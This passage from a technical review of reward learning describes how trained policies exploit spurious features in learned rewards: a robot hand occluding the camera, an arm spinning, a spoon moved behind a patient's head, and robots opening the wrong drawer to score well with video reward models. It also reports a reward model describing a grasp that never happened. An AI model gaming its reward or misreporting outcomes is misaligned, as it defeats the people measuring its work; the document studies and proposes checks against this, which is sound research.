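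A model can use a shortcut in place of an unlisted cause. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, favours models with few nonzero weights. If a shortcut and an unlisted cause are perfectly correlated in the training data, a model trained with this penalty may put all the weight on the shortcut and none on the cause. If one shortcut carries the information of two causes, the penalty can favour the shortcut over the causes.

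An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, spreads weight across correlated features. For example, an outcome might exactly equal an unlisted cause, while a shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with that cause, and all three have a standard deviation of one. Ordinary regression gives the cause a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the weights become 0.81 and 0.14, so the penalty makes the model rely partly on the shortcut.

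Hong and colleagues state as a proposition that an L2 penalty never increases the weight on a shortcut, but this example and their own simulations contradict it. The simulated outcome depended on two listed and two unlisted causes. Every penalty they tried worked when the shortcut correlated only with listed causes, but L1, L2 and their combination all increased the model's dependence on the shortcut when it correlated with unlisted causes.

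A fourth method succeeded in both cases by penalising each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect. Hong and colleagues set that effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which gave the method almost perfect information about which feature to remove. Its success shows that this information is useful, but not how to obtain it. In small neural networks, penalties on the first layer became less effective even when the shortcut correlated only with listed causes.

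They also tried to predict how long patients stay in intensive care from 19 variables in hospital records. They added ten artificial shortcuts that tracked the length of stay in the training data and were random in the test data. These shortcuts were hard to remove with the penalties because they were so closely tied to the outcome. The researchers had also classed a variable as a known cause if its correlation with length of stay was above 0.1. That rule is a poor guide to causation and could exempt a shortcut from the penalty.

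### Deleting a protected attribute

A protected attribute such as sex is hard to remove from a photograph. Alavi trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. It recognised 85% of blond women but only 45% of blond men.

An automatic system then proposed edits to break the link with sex. Its checks rejected direct edits because too many changed the hair or the person, so it instead added and removed beards and changed a stadium background. After Alavi retrained the last layer on the edited pictures, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group was 35.0%, compared with 43.5% after the same retraining without edits. Alavi suspects that the beard edits disturbed parts of the face that also show hair colour, but did not test this.

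An engineer can delete an attribute completely from a table of data, but other attributes correlated with it remain. For example, a bank might train a model on past decisions in which its staff approved 80% of loan applicants from group A and 40% from group B, regardless of where they lived. The groups are the same size. In group A, 80% of people live in the north of the city and 20% in the south, and in group B the shares are reversed.

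The table shows the predicted chance of approval under three models. The last follows Pope and Sydnor, who fit a model that includes the protected attribute and then average over that attribute when making predictions.

| Applicant | Attribute included | Attribute deleted | Attribute averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, north | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| Group A, south | 80% | 48% | 60% |
| Group B, north | 40% | 72% | 60% |
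| Group B, south | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Group A average | 80% | 67.2% | 60% |
| Group B average | 40% | 52.8% | 60% |

Deleting the attribute narrows the gap between the groups from 40 points to 14.4. The remaining 36% is the square of the 0.6 correlation between group and district. With a correlation of 0.9, 81% of the gap would remain. Real records contain many features that correlate with an attribute, and together they can predict it better than any one of them.

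Deleting the attribute also changes which applicants the model disadvantages. For people from group A who live in the south, the predicted chance of approval falls from 80% to 48%, although the bank's staff never treated southern applicants differently. This is absorbed credit, since the model gave no weight to the district until the engineer removed the attribute. Giving a northern address would not have helped an applicant under the original model, but after the deletion it raises the predicted chance of approval by 24 points.

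## Do rewards learned from preferences and demonstrations pick up spurious features in control tasks?

In control tasks, a policy can act to produce the features that a learned reward scores highly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, in which a simulated robot was trained on human judgements to grasp objects. The robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

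In OpenAI's experiment, evaluators judged short video clips, in which a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. The reward model learned to predict those judgements, so it scored whether the object looked grasped from the camera's position. More judgements from the same angle would have repeated the mistake, so OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge. This case is exploitation. OpenAI gives no measurements and reports only that the lines fixed this particular problem.

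*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method. Evaluators compare clips one or two seconds long, and training fits a Bradley-Terry model to the clips' total scores. New clips come from the current policy throughout training. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. That policy exploited an incomplete reward rather than a spurious feature, because avoiding lost points is part of playing well.

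### Accurate rewards, poor policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem systematically in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. The simulator computes the true reward.

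The researchers recorded attempts by an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. They labelled pairs of attempts using the true reward, trained a reward model on up to 52,326 pairs, and then trained a new policy on the learned reward. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward, and cells with two figures list the learned-reward policy first.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
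|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

In every task, the worse policy scored higher on the learned reward, so poor optimisation can't explain the failures. They count as exploitation because the true reward and success rate are measured independently of the learned reward, and the researchers traced the high scores to particular features.

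In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Angular velocity correlated slightly with reward in the training data, and the learned reward rose slightly with it. A feature with a small weight can still dominate the learned reward if the policy can change that feature enough. If the weight on speed is a fiftieth of the weight on distance, spinning increases the learned reward more than reducing distance does once the policy can change speed by over fifty times as much as distance.

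In Feeding, most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in metres, negative in front of it and positive behind it. The true reward includes a distance penalty, $-|d|$, while the learned reward increased with $d$. The two agree when $d$ is negative. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, however, the true term is −0.1, while a learned term equal to $d$ would be +0.1. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

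More data did not reliably help. In Reacher, going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7 and the success rate rose only from 4% to 10%. In Feeding, the success rate rose much more, from 5.7% to 60.3%.

Larger reward models gave steady gains only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In one comparison, a larger model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training behaviour (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the behaviour the policies went on to produce (0.707 against 0.598).

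Errors in the preferences had a similar effect. Tien and colleagues simulated evaluators who chose somewhat randomly, gave less weight to earlier events, skipped pairs of bad attempts, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies got much worse while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models trained on less data that had 98.5% accuracy.

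### Removing an input from the reward model

Reacher's inputs include joint angles, angular velocities and the target's coordinates, none of which is a separate term in the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractors in stages and retrained, the policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed. The reward model had rewarded effort at one joint, but after the distractors were removed it mostly penalised that effort, as the true reward does. At least some of the credit previously given to the distractors therefore seems to have moved to the right feature.

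Removing the distractors did not help in Feeding, because the main error concerned the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. After the removal, the optimised policy's divergence from the training behaviour rose from 4.7 to 7.0. The policy may have exploited another feature more heavily, but the researchers did not trace the increase to any feature.

They also hid a true cause, the food's location, from the reward model. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model's input included this information and 4.0% of the time when it did not. Without it, the robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food's location, so the task could be done without this information, and the problem was in learning the reward.

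Without the food information, the reward model put more weight on a joint angle, two components of the robot's action and one component of the spoon's distance from the mouth. This is the closest the study comes to showing relocation, since removing one input increased the model's reliance on others. But the removed input was a cause of success, not an exploited feature. The evidence is also partly ambiguous because the model with full information gave the distance component a similar weight.

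Tien and colleagues then tried to keep the policy near the training behaviour. They trained a discriminator to recognise unfamiliar behaviour, froze it, and subtracted a penalty based on its output. Performance got worse at the penalty strengths they tried, which they attribute to the policy exploiting the discriminator as well as the learned reward. Laidlaw and colleagues instead kept training their discriminator on the policy's new behaviour. Tien and colleagues did not identify a new exploited feature, so their result doesn't establish that exploitation moved from one feature to another.

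Collecting new comparisons during training didn't solve the problem either. Over 50 rounds, the researchers added ten attempts by the current policy to the data and updated both the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed low, but the policy still performed poorly, so Christiano's remedy for Pong doesn't work in every task.

### Inspecting and reusing a learned reward

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, looked for shortcuts in the reward model itself. They measured which parts of an image affected the model's output, then tested their guesses on edited images.

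In one small grid world, an agent earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal square and 0 otherwise. The reward model seemed to have learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. When the researchers deleted the goal from the image, the model's output was close to 1. When they added a second goal and placed the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0, although it should have been 1.

Yet in a world with two goals, a policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The learned reward was about zero on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The reward would fail if the world contained an object that erased the goals, since the agent would earn reward for touching it.

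In the video game Seaquest, the reward model relied mainly on the score display, which changes in the same frame as the reward. In Breakout, the display updates one step later, and the model relied on the ball instead. After the researchers removed Seaquest's display, the model's output became noisy, but a new policy still earned 540 points, 58% of the 934 earned by a policy trained on the true reward. With the display present, the figure was 41%.

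Michaud and colleagues found that their reward models used a shortcut, but not that an agent exploited it. They trained the models directly on the true reward, using an expert's play, so errors in human judgement did not affect the result.

McKinney and colleagues tested learned rewards by freezing them and training new policies on them from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the original policy trained while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. Longer training improved the original policy but made the frozen reward worse for training new ones. In the run with the longest training, most comparisons showed good running, and the researchers suspect that this is why the reward model guided an untrained policy poorly.

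McKinney and colleagues showed how such a failure can arise in a grid world with two rooms. The original policy usually stayed in the rewarding room, so the reward model had little data from the other room and sometimes assigned it very high rewards. Some new policies went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The failing policies exploited reward errors outside the data, but the paper did not link those errors to a feature that had accompanied success in training, so the result does not show exploitation through a spurious feature.

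*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the same test to faulty rewards corrected using preferences. New policies were close to optimal in traffic, pandemic and blood-glucose simulations. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than were used during the repair. A repair may therefore hold only up to the optimisation pressure at which it was tested. No particular feature explains the decline, so it isn't evidence of relocation.

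### Copying an expert's actions

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw, without learning a reward. The policy can still learn a shortcut. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to predict braking from the light. It then fails to brake on the road, because the light only comes on after the policy brakes.

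Researchers tested whether policies trained to imitate experts pick up spurious features by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's inputs in several control tasks and video games. Experts often repeat an action, so this input helps to predict the next one. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In Pong, the extra input improved prediction but lowered the score.

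De Haan and colleagues also cite another group's simulated driving experiments. Policies that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's behavior better than policies that did not, but drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

This is evidence of a shortcut, not of reward hacking, because the policy isn't optimising a score for its behaviour. The comparison shows that withholding a misleading cue can help. De Haan and colleagues propose training one network to act on any subset of the inputs, then using expert answers or task rewards to find the subset that works best. Because the search compares whole subsets, it can reject several shortcuts at once.

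Withholding an input doesn't always remove the cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that see several past observations and learn to repeat the previous action. Even if the previous action isn't a separate input, a policy may be able to infer it from changes between observations. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) also points out that dropping an input that invites shortcuts can improve a robot policy's generalisation but may remove information that other tasks need.

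Sometimes the better fix is to give the model a causal input it lacks. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), a robot learned to pull objects out of clutter more gently when it had force readings. The researchers suspect that, without them, the policy had relied on visual details that happened to coincide with the demonstrator's reactions to force. If they are right, this would match Tien's result with the hidden food.

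These problems persist in current robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists policies that tie actions to a camera viewpoint, and driving policies that use the speed reading to learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Each problem has so far needed its own fix or laborious questioning of an expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one also works for another.

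### Telling the expert from the learner

Adversarial imitation does learn a reward from demonstrations. A discriminator network estimates the probability $D(s)$ that an observation $s$ came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner's reward is

$$R(s) = -\ln\big(1-D(s)\big)$$

When the discriminator can't distinguish the learner from the expert, $D=0.5$ and the learner receives a reward of 0.69 per step, compared with only 0.01 at $D=0.01$. The discriminator keeps training as the learner improves.

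In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial imitation learning pushes the discriminator towards spurious features. At first, the discriminator can recognise the learner by its clumsy behaviour. As the learner improves, that difference fades, leaving only irrelevant ones. The discriminator can therefore shift from relying on a true feature to relying on a spurious one without anyone removing an exploit.

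In support of this, they found that the learner did better when they ended its attempts soon after signs of success. This kept successful behaviour rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator could still use it to identify the expert. However, better performance is only indirect evidence about which features the discriminator used.

They also tested a specific shortcut in a task where a simulated robot had to lift a red block. With early stopping, the standard method earned a reward of about 165 out of 200, but this fell to about 30 when they added two irrelevant blocks. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations, and it classified new expert demonstrations as the learner's.

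When the learner's training attempts started from the same block positions as the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell attempts from demonstrations, and performance improved greatly. This controlled comparison shows that the shortcut had hurt performance. It doesn't show whether the discriminator then relied more on another cue, because the researchers did not measure that.

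The learner can't choose where the blocks start, so it can't exploit the reward by copying that feature. Instead, it no longer gets a useful signal for how to improve. *SeMAIL* (2023) reports a similar failure when the expert and the learner had different video backgrounds. The discriminator gave the learner's behaviour a probability close to zero, so the learner received almost no reward.

Żołna and colleagues' solution uses the first ten frames of each attempt, before the expert or the learner has done much. Any difference between the expert's and the learner's frames at this stage should be irrelevant to the task, so training penalises the discriminator for telling them apart. With the two extra blocks present, this raised the reward from about 30 to about 180. The method needs no list of spurious features, but it can miss differences that appear only later in an attempt. The researchers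 argue that removing only some irrelevant differences will still improve performance. This may not always hold, since Alavi found that partial removal made some cases worse for classifiers.

### Asking for reasons

A preference shows which attempt is better but not why. If the better attempt always involves a large red cube and the worse one a small blue cube, size and colour explain the choices equally well. ReCouPLe, the method introduced in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), therefore attaches a short reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger".

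A neural network turns an attempt $\tau$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(\tau)$. A language model does the same for the task description, giving $\theta$, and for the reason, giving $\psi$. The reward is the product $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$. ReCouPLe splits it into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

$$r_\parallel = \frac{(\phi^\top\psi)(\psi^\top\theta)}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}, \qquad r_\perp = \phi^\top\theta - r_\parallel$$

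Training makes $r_\parallel$ predict the preference. In the strict version, it also pushes $r_\perp$ towards the same value for both attempts, so that features outside the stated reason can't explain the choice. A looser version only pushes the difference in $r_\parallel$ to exceed the difference in $r_\perp$. Another term limits how much of the reward can come from $r_\parallel$.

The researchers tested this in simulations where a robot had to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. They then swapped the colours. The table shows how often reward models working from camera images still preferred the correct attempt:

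| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Four tasks, reasons as an extra training target | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| Four tasks, strict ReCouPLe | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

The single-task model for Pull fell from 100% accuracy before the swap to 5.3% after it, so it was relying almost entirely on colour. Training on all four tasks recovered much of the lost accuracy without any reasons, because the colour cue pointed in opposite directions in different tasks. Adding reasons recovered most of the rest. Reasons helped less, and less consistently, when the models received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images. In the four-task test with these descriptions, strict ReCouPLe raised accuracy on Pick from 70.7% to 77.3% but lowered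 it on Pull from 90.7% to 86.0%.

ReCouPLe may have an advantage over removing shortcuts one by one, because its strict version suppresses every difference outside the stated reason. That should make it harder for the reward model to shift to another spurious feature. However, each experiment had only one planted distractor, and Hwang and colleagues did not test for such a shift. Their accuracy results show reliance on a spurious feature. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often, but that alone doesn't show that the other policies exploited colour.

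All the preferences and reasons were synthetic, and real people may give incomplete or mistaken reasons. Collecting reasons might not take too much work, though, because accuracy on Pick with numerical inputs was 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, compared with 82.0% when all of them did.

### Choosing which attempts to compare

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tried to separate causes from spurious features by choosing comparisons more carefully. In three of their grid-world tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Most recorded attempts end at the goal, so calm water accompanies success, but a reward for calm water would reward the agent for stopping anywhere.

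The IMPEC method picks the attempt whose rank would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, then inserts it into an ordered list by comparing it with others. Each position in the list implies many further preferences. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, the evaluator doesn't have to compare A with C.

In a task that also contained lava, with a budget of 300 comparisons, policies trained with IMPEC earned an average true return of 17.7, while those trained on randomly chosen comparisons earned 8.7. The difference arose mainly because fewer IMPEC runs learned the spurious goal. This is exploitation, because policies trained on the confused rewards pursued that goal and earned little true reward.

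The evidence for the remedy is weaker. In a test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and random selection failed six times, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance ($p = 0.08$). Choosing informative comparisons without keeping the ordered list also failed six times, so active selection alone may not be enough.

Random selection needed 1,500 comparisons, five times the budget, to become about as consistent as IMPEC. More data can help in this task because an agent sometimes stops away from the goal, which gives examples of calm water without success. When two features always occur together, more data of the same kind can't show which one the reward should depend on. In Hwang's single-task data, the larger cube always had the same colour, so further comparisons would fit a reward for colour as well as one for size.

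## How do robots exploit reward models that judge from camera images?

Each learned reward in those control tasks covered a single task, and most took their inputs from a simulator. A physical robot usually has only its cameras, so engineers have begun to use general reward models that score videos of many robots doing many tasks. These models start as vision-language models, networks trained on large collections of images and text.

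Hand-written rewards for physical robots take a lot of work to create and break easily. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) mentions rewards that check whether an object is in place by tracking coloured pixels in part of the camera image. The usual alternative is for a person to label every attempt as a success or failure. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a label doesn't show whether a failed attempt came close, which is a serious problem in long tasks where success is rare.

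### From camera frames to a score

The simplest way to compute a reward from camera images is to use a vision-language model without further training. The model converts the image and the written instruction into two lists of numbers, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which should be high when the image matches the instruction. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed these lists for images of five simulated tasks from three viewpoints and found that the lists clustered by viewpoint rather than by task. The reward also rose and fell while a robot was steadily completing its task.

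Newer models learn from robot videos. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, describe one that takes an instruction and eight frames. A learned marker follows each frame, and two small networks use the model's internal state at that marker to predict how far the task has advanced and whether it has succeeded. The progress network divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and gives bin $i$ a probability $\hat p_{t,i}$ at frame $t$. The progress score is the average of the bin centres $z_i$, weighted by these probabilities:

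$$\hat p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{10} z_i\,\hat p_{t,i}$$

In an expert's demonstration, Robometer's target progress for frame $t$ of $T$ is $t/T$, so the fourth of eight frames counts as half done. That rule doesn't work for failed attempts, so Robometer learns from those by comparing them with successful ones. To tie the score to the instruction, training also pairs videos with instructions for other tasks and sets their target progress to zero. The data include over a million recordings from 21 types of robot.

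In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models to score whole videos of robot attempts from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (complete). Most public robot recordings show successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short or changing the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot could be relabeled as a failed attempt to clean the pot. Training the smaller model without these artificial failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

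RoboReward 8B had an average error of 0.67 points, the lowest of the 22 models compared. Training a physical arm with it raised the arm's success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person labelled every attempt instead, the arm reached 75% on the towel task and 90% on the drawer task.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. They compared models ranging from untrained to fully trained, so the result shows that very inaccurate reward models train policies poorly. It does not show that accurate ones are free of errors that a policy could exploit for reward.

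### Mistakes that training can reinforce

Lee and colleagues illustrate such errors with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed, and when asked to describe the video, it reported a grasp and a pull that had not happened. It gave only 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer. It also gave 5 out of 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. Lee and colleagues attribute part of RoboReward's remaining shortfall to errors of this kind, but all three examples come from Gemini.

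Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave the top score when a physical robot picked up the wrong object. A high score also ended the attempt, so the robot could not correct its mistake. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% after training with RoboReward, compared with 85% after training with Robometer. The researchers say that the false positives reinforced the wrong behaviour, but the evidence for exploitation is incomplete because they do not report how often each trained policy picked up the wrong object.

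Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot to pick up a nut and fit it in place, using an ordinary vision-language model's judgment of whether each attempt had succeeded as the reward. The model often judged an attempt successful as soon as the robot had picked up the nut. Over training, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero. Every successful assembly requires picking up the nut first, and the policy seems to have learned to collect the reward at that step.

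Their remedy was to rewrite the instruction before training the policy. They took three expert demonstrations, cut each into clips ending at different moments, and labelled whether the task was complete at the end of each clip. A second vision-language model then looked at examples of wrong answers and proposed a new instruction, which they kept if it raised

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the reward model correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. In a can-moving task, the best instruction cut false positives from 26.1% to zero, but TPR fell from 100% to 68.8%. The formula gives TPR so little weight that an instruction that made the model reject everything would score 1.000, just below the chosen instruction's 1.007. To avoid ending up with such an instruction, Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search ten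 times for each task and kept the best result.

The new instructions led to better policies in simulation. On a physical robot learning to put a lid on a pot, training with the new instruction worked about as well as training with a manually defined success criterion. However, the search used only expert demonstrations, so the false positives it could correct were mostly rewards given before the task was finished. The demonstrations would not have included mistakes such as putting the lid on the wrong pot.

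### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues studied this kind of mistake. They asked a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. The simulator measured both distances, but the reward models had no access to them.

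The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, without any learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained copies of it with different rewards for 5,040 attempts each, then tested every copy from the same 512 random seeds. The main Robometer reward was the predicted probability of success at the last frame. The table shows the average changes in percentage points:

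| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failure | Any further opening of the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| Robometer, published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five Robometer runs, and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five runs trained on true completion. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results. With eight runs per reward, a difference this large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 times. Both sets of policies had moved about equally far from the starting policy, so a larger overall change in the Robometer runs does not explain the difference.

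The last column includes attempts that opened both drawers. Across the eight Robometer runs, about half of the added successes also opened the upper drawer, compared with about a quarter with true completion.

This is exploitation, although Laidlaw's definition would not count it as reward hacking, because the success rate rose. The starting policy's average scores were 0.64 for success, 0.61 for a wrong-drawer failure and about 0.18 for other failures. Turning an ordinary failure into a wrong-drawer failure therefore raised the score nearly as much as turning it into a success. At those averages, the two changes each contributed about 0.047 to the rise in score.

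Luo and colleagues also tracked how individual attempts changed in a second experiment, with a different cabinet position and a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. After further training with Robometer, 302 ordinary failures had become successes and 189 had become wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes had become wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures had become successes. Training mostly replaced low-scoring failures, and the reward did little to favor successes over wrong-drawer failures as replacements.

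Robometer's published recipe made one part of the problem worse. It penalizes the robot for each step and ends the attempt when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a large set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, but only 73% of successes did. The failures also passed it earlier, at step 236 on average compared with step 295, so they received a smaller total penalty.

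The exploit also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm and cabinet without further training, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2%, and the completion policies in 10.0%. The size of the gap between the two rewards is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 percentage points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with completion.

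A more restricted kind of training produced outright reward hacking. Luo and colleagues froze the robot's control network and trained only the choice of which of 24 fixed random inputs to give it. In this version, the reward model scored wrong-drawer failures higher than successes. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

### How a good accuracy figure hid the fault

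A common measure of a reward model is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer scored 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when the failures were limited to wrong-drawer failures.

The overall figure is a weighted average. Let $S$ stand for successes, $W$ for wrong-drawer failures and $N$ for other failures, and let $\lambda$ be the share of failures that are of type $W$. Then

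$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda)A_{S,N}$$

There were 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others, so $\lambda$ was 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well, with a figure of 0.914, and those failures dominated the average. Even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76. In the second drawer experiment, Robometer ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not. Its overall figure was still 0.813, but 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts had opened the wrong drawer.

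The success rate didn't reveal the increase in wrong-drawer failures either, because it rose too. The exponential tilt predicts that successes and wrong-drawer failures will both become more common when both score above the policy's average.

To find out which feature determined the score, Luo and colleagues kept the videos fixed and changed the instruction. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, the average score of attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, when it should have fallen. The average for attempts that had originally failed by opening the wrong drawer fell from 0.62 to 0.60, even though they now matched the instruction. Robometer's scores therefore depended on whether the task was opening a drawer or picking up a cup, but hardly on which drawer was named. RoboReward 8B had the same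 fault, although its scoring guide assigns the lowest score to handling the wrong object.

This probably happens because, in most training videos, the drawer that opens is the one named in the instruction. Robometer's mismatched examples usually come from different tasks, so a model can reject them without learning to distinguish one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the instructed action on a different object in the same scene.

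### A check before training

The tilt depends only on the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so an engineer can look for a dangerous reward before optimising anything. Luo and colleagues propose the following steps:

1. Run the starting policy, for a few hundred attempts if possible.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, using simulator measurements or a person watching the videos.
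3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of wrong-object failures with the average of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The last step requires judging which attempts a failure would replace. A wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so its score should be compared with the average over all attempts. Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures at 0.61 and all attempts at 0.32, which correctly suggests that wrong-drawer failures will become more common.

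In the second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Because stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes, unlike in the first task. Robometer tended to score stacks higher when the cube came from the lower position.

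Luo and colleagues fixed their predictions for three arrangements before training. The last column gives the share of attempts that stacked the decoy, before and after:

| Decoy and its position | Target stack's score | Decoy stack's score | Prediction | Decoy stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red, lower | 0.55 | 0.67 | Growth | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red, upper | 0.73 | 0.52 | No growth | 18% → 0% |
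| Near-red or blue, lower | 0.67 | 0.45 | No growth | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on true success instead of Robometer's scores eliminated decoy stacks, so Robometer's scores had caused the increase. In the other two arrangements, training on Robometer's scores raised success to 88% and 84%.

In the third arrangement, the target's position earned more reward overall, even though the near-red decoy was again in the position that Robometer favoured. The policy used the same position preference whichever decoy was present, and Robometer gave blue decoys such low scores that they outweighed the near-red decoy's advantage. Considering the near-red decoy alone would have wrongly suggested growth.

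The drawer comparison would have given two false alarms here, because decoy stacks outscored the average attempt in all three arrangements. An engineer therefore has to understand how the starting policy makes its choices, which may be difficult in a more complicated task.

The check was right in all nine studies with full training, and seven of those predictions came before the training. It takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its main weakness is that somebody has to think of the failure first and find examples of it. It can also miss new behaviour that training creates, because reweighting old attempts can't reveal behaviour that the starting policy never produces. The nine studies covered only two tasks.

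### Repairing the reward

Stopping training early would have limited the damage but not prevented it. In the second drawer experiment, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of training, 2.0 after half, 2.7 after three-quarters and 3.8 at the end.

Another idea is to score each video under both the real instruction and a rival one that names the upper drawer, then subtract the second score from the first, which should cancel whatever the model awards for opening any drawer. But the model scored successful attempts, which opened the middle drawer, higher under the rival instruction than under the real one. After subtraction, successes scored about −0.07 and wrong-drawer failures about +0.02, and a success outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 19% of the time.

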